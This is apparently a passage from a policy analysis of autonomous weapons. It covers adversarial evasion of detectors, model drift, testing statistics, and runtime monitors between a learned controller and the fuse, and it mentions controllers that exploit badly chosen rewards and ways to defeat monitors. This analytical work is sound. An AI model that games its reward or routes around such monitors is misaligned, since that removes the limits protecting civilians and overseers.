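The best-known case of people outwitting a detector comes from a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers trained a system to recognise people by showing it Marines walking about, then challenged the Marines to approach it unnoticed. The Marines worked out how in a day, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which retells the story from a book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons. Some hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a tree. The story is better sourced than the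 one about Soviet anti-tank dogs, and it shows that soldiers can find gaps in the training data without knowing anything about neural networks.

The Marines made the system miss people, which doesn't breach a weapon's limits. But hiding can still make a weapon more dangerous to everyone else. In the earlier example of a district with 10 tanks, 6 of them and about one other vehicle passed the strict threshold. If the enemy hides its tanks so well that only one passes, about half of what the drones attack will not be tanks. The classifier still rejects buses as well as before, but the drones that would have hit tanks are still searching for targets.

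Decoys and altered patterns can directly cause a weapon to attack the wrong target. In the laboratory, researchers print designs that make a detector miss an object or mislabel it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that the results depend heavily on the camera and the distance. A design may work in one image but fail in the next, or fool a visible-light camera but not a thermal one. A weapon that tracks an object over many images with two kinds of sensor is therefore harder to fool than most of these experiments suggest.

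Evidence from the field is thinner, and some of it concerns human observers rather than learned perception. The Washington Post reported in 2022, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, presumably because Russian drone crews mistook them for real ones. Russia has also laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, as satellite images showed in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the next year that tyres on the wings made it hard for image-matching software to recognise an aircraft. The plastic sheeting around the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia has the same purpose. These cases show that armies and cities consider such tricks worthwhile, but not how often the tricks work against learned weapons.

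### Months and years

All these experiments compare performance under different conditions, and none follows a weapon's software through a year of use. A frozen model becomes less accurate over time only if conditions change.

Wildlife cameras are a useful stand-in for sentry guns because both watch one place for years. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) describes a model that was trained on pictures from July 2017 and did worse on pictures from 2019, after the background at the sites had changed. But the background did not change noticeably between sunrise and sunset on the same day. This suggests that the passage of time alone would do little to reduce a model's accuracy during a drone's 20-minute flight. If a military unit tests the drone's model on video recorded in the same area that morning, the results should still apply in the afternoon,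 unless the weather changes or the drone flies somewhere that looks different.

The broadest study of ageing models, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), included no images. Vela, Sharp and colleagues applied four kinds of model to 32 sets of records, such as flight delays, hospital waiting times, weather and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data and tested it at many later dates. Performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is the share of combinations that got worse, though people sometimes quote it as the amount of accuracy lost. Some models stayed accurate for years. One neural network worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a simpler model on the same data remained steady.

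Forecasting a flight delay is very different from recognising a truck, so the 91% figure does not apply to weapons. The abrupt failure is more relevant because it means a good first year is weak evidence about the second, even if the data look much the same.

Conditions can also change without doing harm. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) examined self-driving cars that met about 90,000 traffic situations a day. The mix of situations differed from day to day, but results from the first day predicted those of the next two days with errors of only 4.2% and 6.5%. Detecting a change in conditions therefore doesn't by itself show that a weapon has become unsafe.

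Judging by these studies, a frozen classifier will very likely lose accuracy over several years of service, because the seasons, the vehicles and probably the front will all change. We cannot derive a monthly rate of loss from them, because a model that fails in its first snowfall may have worked perfectly for the previous eight months, and one in a desert might last much longer.

### Updates at the front

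Engineers can reply that militaries don't have to leave a model unchanged for years. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write that armies buy hardware on cycles of a decade or more, while AI models can change within hours. They also say that in Ukraine, faster software changes can affect the fighting within months. They do not measure how long an update takes to reach a unit.

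In its first trials in the Middle East in 2017, the software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. Just over a week and a handful of updates later, it reached about 80%, according to a news report reproduced by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). The report doesn't state whether the later video was equally difficult, so some of the improvement may have come from easier images.

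Maven's software had trouble when the scenery changed. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says models that had succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software was unprepared for snow or tanks. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the Americans gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long Russian column outside Kyiv.

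The speed of retraining was apparently not the main obstacle to accuracy. About two years after the overnight retraining, the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers could identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60%, and only 30% in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow, but they presumably do worse too.

Collecting the right pictures may be a bigger problem. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At 30 seconds per label, ten people could finish the 83 hours of labelling in little more than a working day. But if a new vehicle appeared last week, there may not be 10,000 images of it to label. Edited photographs might partly make up for the shortage. In an experiment by Stein and colleagues, they recovered 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage.

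Someone must then install the new model on each drone. Maven runs on servers, where one update reaches every user. A small drone carries its own copy, so a drone stored all autumn may fly in January with the model from August. The Pentagon has found this step hard. Manson told Bateman that software on drones could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time, that new algorithms never arrived on schedule, and that fitting them to many different aircraft was very difficult.

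How much delay in updates an army can tolerate depends on how often the enemy changes its appearance. If the enemy changes every 30 days and an update takes 10 days to reach the drones, they fly with an outdated model a third of the time. If the enemy changes every 10 days, the model is always outdated. Snow arrives without much warning but returns every year, so an army can keep last winter's model and load it again.

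Retraining can also create new mistakes. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network identified 22.4% of vehicles from an angle it had never seen, at a gap of 45°. Shaya then gave it images from that angle for all but a few of the vehicles. Its accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because it mistook most of them for vehicles it had now seen from that angle. An army in a hurry could easily cause the same problem by adding winter pictures of enemy tanks but none of snow-covered buses. The new model may be better at finding tanks but also more likely to label a bus as a tank.

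The results of van Woerden and colleagues suggest that testing only on clear pictures can overstate how much retraining improves a model. Retraining the final layer of one image model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, while its robustness to simulated snow fell from 54% to 36%. Robustness here is the average accuracy across all levels of snow divided by the accuracy on clear pictures, so it can fall even when accuracy in snow does not. Multiplying the two figures gives average accuracies in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after (0.556 × 0.54 and 0.88 × 0.36). The retrained model was therefore much more accurate on clear pictures but only slightly more accurate in snow.

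In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) expect something similar on a larger scale. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon to do well in trials in temperate Europe, it may perform worse in tropical places that its original training covered. After each update, earlier test results also no longer describe the model in use.

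For now, people make up for some of these weaknesses. An operator who has never seen a bus covered in snow will still recognise it. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. That is the companies' own description, and having an operator decide helps only while the operator can see the target.

### Could automated weapons set each other off?

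A weapon's surroundings include the other side's weapons, some of which may react to it. Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides respond to each other before anyone can intervene. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson says her Pentagon sources expect both sides in a future war to use AI at speeds faster than humans can think.

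The phrase alludes to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a joint investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion through a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and began passing them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In 14 seconds the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss the same afternoon. Futures prices steadied after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

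With weapons, the danger depends on how many further attacks each attack sets off on average. Call this number r. If it is below 1, a single attack leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

attacks, so an r of 0.5 gives two. If r is 1 or more, the chain can continue until someone switches the weapons off or they run out.

For drones that hunt trucks, r is close to zero. When such a drone destroys a truck, nothing in the explosion matches the target profile of the enemy's truck-hunting drones, so it does not trigger an attack from them. The drones can still attack large numbers of the wrong trucks.

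The number, r, is higher when one weapon's attack produces the signal that another weapon detects. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical border system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If a similar system stood on the other side, each burst would trigger the next, and r would be about 1 even though both guns were simple reflexes. Radar-hunting drones could start a weaker chain, because defenders who notice them coming may switch on more radars, giving the drones more targets. In the 1991 accident, the *Missouri*'s chaff triggered the *Jarrett*'s gun, which hit the *Missouri*. The chain stopped after that one link because nothing on the *Missouri* fired back automatically.

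Such a chain would be slower than the comparison with the stock market suggests. A trading program can place order after order within a second, and every other program sees the new price at once. An attack drone explodes once, may need minutes to reach its target, and detects only what is near it. Two groups of small drones would use themselves up, probably slowly enough for their commanders to notice. Guns and missiles facing each other at close range are nearer to the market's speed.

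In another respect, the comparison understates the military risk, because no single authority can stop two hostile armies at once and nobody can undo a strike. The exchange could stop all the traders in that market at the same moment, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's trades.

If weapons that only react lead to a larger war, it will therefore more likely be through people's decisions. If a sentry gun whose model has never seen snow shoots a foreign patrol, the other government has to guess whether somebody ordered the shooting, and it may retaliate with weapons that aren't automatic. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that such weapons make war easier to start, and they add a slower route in which two equal powers drift into small clashes and one of the clashes grows.

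## Can tests and built-in limits show how long a system will stay in bounds?

Tests can show that a weapon seldom breaches its limits, but only for the software and conditions tested, and only down to a modest breach rate. It takes about 30,000 flights without a breach to show that fewer than one flight in 10,000 ends in one. Built-in limits on place and time are easier to trust, because engineers can check them by reasoning through a few lines of code instead of counting flights. Engineers can't check the limit on what the weapon may attack this way, because it depends on a trained network.

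### From one weapon to a fleet

Suppose a weapon is equally likely to commit a breach in every hour it is active. If r is the expected number of breaches per hour, the chance of no breach over T hours is

e^(−rT).

At an invented rate of one breach in 100,000 hours, a weapon active for 1,000 hours has an rT of 0.01 and a 99% chance of no breach. But an army with 1,000 of these weapons accumulates a million hours and should expect about ten breaches. The chance that the whole fleet has none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Around 990 of the 1,000 crews would never see a breach and could sincerely call the weapon reliable.

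The unit of a breach rate matters as much as the number. In the earlier example, 200,000 drones spend a total of 10,000 hours a month unattended, so a rate of one breach per 100,000 hours would mean one breach every ten months. A rate of one breach per 10,000 flights would mean 20 breaches a month. Flights are usually the better unit for small drones.

If r changes over time, the total risk is the area under its curve, and the chance of no breach becomes

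exp(−∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt).

Suppose r starts at one breach per 100,000 hours and climbs steadily, and has doubled after 1,000 hours and tripled after 2,000. Over 5,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 weapons would commit about 175 breaches, compared with 50 at a constant rate. A short test would hardly reveal the difference, because engineers who ran ten weapons for their first 1,000 hours each would most likely record no breach in either case. The Patriot's clock error is an extreme example, since no number of eight-hour tests would have produced the failure.

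### How many clean flights are enough?

If p is the chance of a breach on one flight, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean flights, one can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1 in 100. To get below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean flights, or 300 days at 100 flights a day. If one breach occurs along the way, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

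A weapon has to be far better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true breach rate is 1 in 30,000 flights, three times better than required, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 flights without a breach. For an 80% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 134,000. A manager with a deadline therefore has a reason to ask for a shorter test, or to argue that a breach shouldn't count.

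Testing cannot practically demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation engineers want. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of software on which lives depend. A common target for such software is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

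Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict the future failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, but these also turned out to need too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will not fail together. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 flights, independently, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million. But if just 1% of one version's failures also occur in the other, both fail once in a million flights, which is a hundred times as often. Confirming the rate of one in 100 million by experiment would take 300 million flights, so Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers may not simply assume independence. Experiments with multiple versions supported their doubts.

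Their argument applies only partly to weapons. Armies accept that some shells go astray, and nobody expects a cheap drone to be as dependable as an airliner's controls. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is expensive but possible to demonstrate, especially if the drones carry dummy charges and can be reused. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the British Ministry of Defence, concludes that methods for quantifying reliability will not suit every piece of software but give valuable support to risk management where they do.

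But the difficulty returns with large fleets. To show that an army should expect less than one breach in a campaign of N flights, testers need about 3N flights without a breach. For a month with 200,000 drone flights, they would need about 600,000 test flights, equal to three months of wartime flying at that rate.

### Why war spoils the estimate

The rule of three works if the tests are independent and resemble actual use. American self-destructing mines passed almost 67,000 tests without a failure, which by this rule supports a failure rate below 1 in 22,000, but mine clearance in Kuwait suggested a rate of around 1% or more.

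Rare conditions can cause most of a system's breaches. Suppose a drone completes 30,000 test flights in good weather without a breach, but breaches its limits on 1 in 100 flights over snow. If 5% of its wartime flights are over snow, its overall breach rate is at least 1 in 2,000, five times the 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to support. Testing each condition separately would reveal this, but ten conditions would need 300,000 flights for the same assurance in each.

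An enemy can make the rare condition common. If soldiers discover a pattern of paint or netting that makes the drone attack the wrong thing, they can use it everywhere, and the drone's average performance under earlier conditions no longer means much. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about generative AI in fields such as logistics, calls expected performance "a weak guide" when rare failures cause most of the harm. It recommends testing a system against the worst disturbance within a defined range. This is a better approach for weapons too, but its guarantee covers only that range, and an enemy will look for disturbances that the testers left out.

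Weapons with the same software also tend to fail together. In the fleet example, the ten expected breaches could come from unrelated accidents in different places. The expected number would also be ten if there were a 1% chance that a hidden fault would make all 1,000 weapons breach their limits on the same day, perhaps when the date changes. In that case the army would probably see no breaches, but might see a thousand. Years without a breach would be weak evidence against such a fault. Test flights can also share causes of failure, so 30,000 flights over one range with the same 20 vehicles may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones.

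Updates further reduce the evidence for each version of the software. If an army flies 100 tests a day but changes the software every month, each version gets about 3,000 flights, enough to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. With weekly changes, each version gets 700, enough for about 1 in 230. Engineers can reuse earlier results if they change only one part, such as the radio, and can show that the change doesn't affect the rest. After retraining, it is much harder to determine which old results still hold. Incremental certification would let officials approve a change without starting again, and the fortiss white paper by Sofia and colleagues schedules work on it for 2027 to 2029.

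### Simulation and proof

A simulator can run a million missions overnight, and engineers can include rare situations in as many of them as they like. Simulation is particularly good at exposing faults in situations that people can imagine but could not safely stage, such as a school bus driving between a tank and the drone diving at it.

Simulation cannot measure the effect of things that nobody put into the simulator. Suppose 0.1% of real flights meet something missing from the simulator, and the weapon breaches its limits on 10% of those flights. That adds 1 breach per 10,000 flights, even if the simulated rate is zero. More simulated flights would not reduce this figure, but real flights might reveal what is missing. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) makes the general point that only testing can validate our understanding of the real world, including the human operators.

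A practical approach is to combine live tests with simulation and keep correcting the simulator. In December 2025 GAO recommended that Pentagon policies require testers to join programmes early and test repeatedly, using digital twins (virtual copies of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one). The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Sofia and colleagues also want simulation early in weapon design, but acknowledge that methods developed for cars and factories still need to be validated against an active opponent.

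Formal proof uses mathematics instead of counting. Engineers write down a property that the software must have and prove that every possible input preserves it. A NASA web page curated by Butler argues that, because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion, developers of life-critical systems have "no choice" but to use such methods. For a drone, engineers could prove that the attack signal stays off whenever the estimated position is outside the permitted area. The proof would cover all positions, including ones that no test flight reached.

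The proof covers only the drone's estimated position, because analyzing the code can't show that the drone is actually there. Target recognition is even harder to verify. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image won't change its label, but they can't prove that the network identifies tanks correctly, because they can't define a tank exactly in terms of pixels.

Complexity also limits what engineers can show about a system. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that proof is tractable only if engineers design a system for it from the start, and that reliability calculations require the number of interacting parts to stay low. This favours putting the limits into a small separate program instead of trying to prove things about everything on board.

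### What the built-in limits guarantee

| Built-in limit | What it guarantees while its parts work | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Location limit | No attack starts while the estimated position is outside the area | False satellite signals, drift after jamming, a badly drawn map |
| Timer | No attack starts after the set time | A clock that restarts after a power cut, a wrong setting |
| Self-destruction | No live warhead remains after the set time | A dead battery, a damaged detonator, a start signal that never arrives |
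| Monitor | No attack goes ahead if it breaks a rule the monitor can check | False inputs, a route to the fuse that bypasses the monitor |

**Location limits.** A drone that loses satellite positioning can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the error grows as it flies. Suppose the error is 2% of the distance flown and the permitted area is a square with sides of 4 kilometres. After 50 kilometres, the drone could be a kilometre from its estimated position. To be sure of staying inside, it must keep that estimated position at least a kilometre from every edge, which leaves a quarter of the area. After 100 kilometres, the error is 2 kilometres and no usable area is left. Terrain matching can correct the drift if the ground has distinctive features and still looks like the stored images.

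False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because software can easily detect that a signal has disappeared, but may treat a false one as real. Comparing the satellite position with an estimate from speed and heading will expose a sudden jump of 10 kilometres, but an opponent can shift the false position gradually enough to pass for ordinary drift.

Designers also have to decide what the drone does when it can no longer determine its location. The Pentagon's directive allows it to break off or ask an operator, but a drone without a link can only break off. An enemy could then stop every such drone with a jammer, although resistance to jamming is a main reason for building them. Commanders under heavy jamming will therefore want to relax this rule more than any other, even though it is the safest one for civilians.

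Even a perfect location limit does not control what the weapon hits inside the area. In the example of the scattered tank formation, Just Security notes that keeping the swarm in its original search area would not settle whether it may hunt the tanks one by one. If the swarm then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

A timer's cheap quartz clock drifts by about a second a day, which hardly matters on a 20-minute flight, and no enemy signal can change it unless designers let the weapon set its clock by radio. A timer also helps when nobody knows the breach rate, r. If r is constant, halving the running time T in the formula e^(−rT) halves the expected number of breaches, whatever r is. If r rises with time, halving T removes more than half of them. A timer that forced the Patriot to restart every eight hours would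 have kept its clock error small.

A timer doesn't make a weapon any safer during the minutes it is allowed to attack. Designers also have to specify whether the timer only blocks new attacks or also ends one already under way, because a drone that begins its dive ten seconds before the deadline may hit something after time runs out.

**Self-destruction.** A self-destruct charge protects people who come across the weapon later, but only if it still works after a hard landing or a long wait in the cold. If 10,000 drones a month finish their flights without attacking and 2% of the charges fail, 200 live warheads will be left on the ground each month. A working charge can also hurt people, because a drone that runs out of time over a village would explode there. Disarming the warhead electrically avoids the explosion but leaves explosive for someone to collect.

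A monitor is a small program, preferably on its own chip, that sits between the learned controller and the fuse. The controller may request an attack for any reason, including one learned by exploiting a badly chosen reward in training, but the monitor passes the request on only if the position, time and recall status are acceptable. Dai and colleagues' design for generative AI includes a similar arrangement, with continuous monitoring and a safe fallback.

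Reliability engineers can combine proof and testing. Suppose 3,000 clean flights are evidence that the controller makes forbidden requests at a rate below 1 in 1,000 flights, and reviewers are 99% sure that the monitor contains no mistake. Whether the monitor contains a mistake does not depend on what happens during a particular flight, so engineers can multiply the two chances. A forbidden attack should then get through at most once in 100,000 flights. Showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 clean flights. The weak point is the 99%, which is a judgement, and reviewers who are too optimistic about the controller may be too optimistic about the monitor for the same reasons.

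The calculation also leaves out false inputs. If the controller and the monitor use the same position estimate, one false satellite signal gives both the wrong position. The monitor should therefore have its own sensor where possible. The monitor must also control the fuse as well as the steering, though a falling drone with a disarmed warhead can still injure someone.

A monitor can enforce a crude limit on targets if a simple instrument can measure it. For example, a monitor could use a rangefinder to convert a target's size in the image into metres, then block attacks on anything shorter than six metres. That would spare people and most cars, whatever the classifier reported, but not buses. Holding fire is also a safe default for only some weapons. When a drone does not attack a truck, its owners usually lose a drone, but they may lose a ship if its gun does not fire at a real missile.

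### The Pentagon's testing rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 anticipates many of these problems. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested realistically against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. Its definition of failure includes errors caused by jamming, false signals and decoys, so a developer cannot excuse a wrong attack by blaming the enemy. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour.

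The rules require suitable tests after each change to a fielded weapon to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A separate Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, treats AI-written code as unverified. It requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions and developers to record which models and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

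The directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing them, but itself requires only "sufficient confidence". A programme with 300 clean flights and one with 30,000 could both claim to meet that standard, even though the evidence from the first is a hundred times weaker. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the section on testing, so the duty to test seems to remain, but the senior officials who would otherwise check the results before fielding may not see them.

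### Fewer people to check the tests

Much of this depends on the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The directive makes it responsible for standards for retesting and for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order estimates that the changes will save more than $300 million a year.

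Counts of the office's earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. On either count, the office had to cut well over half its civilian staff.

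The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. (Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the cut. The letter's version fits the evidence better, because both sources imply that the office dropped about 90 programmes, and GAO describes 173 as the number whose oversight suffered.) Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. Even so, the workload rose from about two programmes per civilian position to nearly six.

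GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. These warnings come from people who had just lost most of their colleagues, and GAO's public summary does not name a faulty weapon that reached troops. But the office did lose expertise, including in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and false signals.

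The office may not oversee new types of weapon at all. In February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for acquiring weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid some tests. The directive requires testing of autonomous weapons on every route, whether or not the office oversees them. But if a programme is not on the list, the service that wants the weapon may be the only one to judge the results.

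Outsiders can also check less. The office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. The signatories asked for the reports to be restored.

### The argument for going faster

On 12 June 2026, Senator Gallego wrote a letter in response to the White House's order to rewrite the directive (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He was concerned about the danger to American bases abroad, and that a hurried revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and can be stopped. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm during development and testing.

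Gallego describes the existing rules too generously, since the directive requires these properties but cannot ensure them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Gallego was also warning about a revision that had not yet been written. The memorandum that ordered the revision still requires testing, and the White House defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is more than many test programmes attempt. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and called for a plan that includes a dedicated test range.

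The administration argues that slow approval gets people killed too. This argument is strongest for defences against drones, where troops may have nothing else to protect them. In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim approval while the remaining paperwork continues. The memo does not change the rules on using these systems.

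Interim approval can be reasonable, but the early months of service then become part of the test. If a system enters service after 300 clean trials, its breach rate could still be close to 1 in 100, and 10,000 uses could produce about 100 breaches. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a breach does. A net that catches the wrong drone does little harm, while a missile that hits a helicopter kills its crew. The army also has to record every use so that it can learn the actual breach rate, and it has to be ready to withdraw the system.

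Better testing could also save time. GAO found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly during development, and that the Pentagon considers modern testing crucial to faster delivery. According to the letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August.

Pressure for speed may also change who does the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate committee's draft defence law would give a new command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests. The command would know better than anyone how its drones behave in the field, but it would also be judging weapons it was eager to use.

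Hegseth's counter-drone memo also forbids the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Engineers can usually tell by inspection whether a new mounting bracket on a gun does that. But a weapon with a retrained network may have the same code, camera and warhead as before and still attack different things, and engineers can find out only by testing it again.

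## Do the people in charge hold the limits or widen them?

The people in charge do both. In experiments, soldiers and cadets seldom follow a machine blindly when they can look at the evidence themselves, but many real attacks give them no chance to look. The greater threat to a weapon's limits is probably that officers under pressure deliberately allow more automatic fire or accept more civilian deaths. In the few well-known cases where they tightened the limits again, the deaths had begun to hurt their own side.

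### What a supervisor needs

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to see what the weapon is about to hit, recognise the mistake, and get an order through before impact. Suppose the supervisor has a usable picture in 90% of cases, spots the mistake in 80% of those, and gets the order through in time in 70% of those. The supervisor would then stop about half of all wrong attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). If the weapon has no radio link, the supervisor cannot stop any of them, and people can supervise the weapon only by deciding whether to launch it and with what limits.

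A supervisor needs a way to check what a machine reports, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had one. In September 1983 a warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Petrov knew the system was new, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and checked with the ground radar crews, who had detected nothing. Petrov told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide and no second source to check.

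People also supervise each weapon less closely when they control more of them. Hindustan Times reports that in January Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, though nobody outside China has verified the claim. If each drone found one target and the soldier spent ten seconds on each, checking them all would take 33 minutes, longer than many small drones can fly. The soldier could tell the swarm where to go but could not check each target it attacked.

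### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when that advice is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person had ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they randomized whether its advice was right.

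People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20% of the time, those with a little more switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

That may be right, but switching is not a mistake if the advice is good. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing should listen to a well-tested adviser. So the experiment is useful evidence about who defers to a machine, but weaker evidence about who defers too much.

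For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all the easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
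| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all the easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow bad advice, even after adjusting for practice scores. Their training may explain this, but so may the kind of person who goes to West Point, or the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became common.

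The last row is less reliable. The cadets answered 1,180 easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in about 44% of rounds, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes selecting rounds in which they disagreed. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower. Kahn and colleagues also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion. They write that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, but the system could not do that.

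The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. A sensible officer should give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but this makes the officer dependent on whoever writes the test report. In the experiment, the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one.

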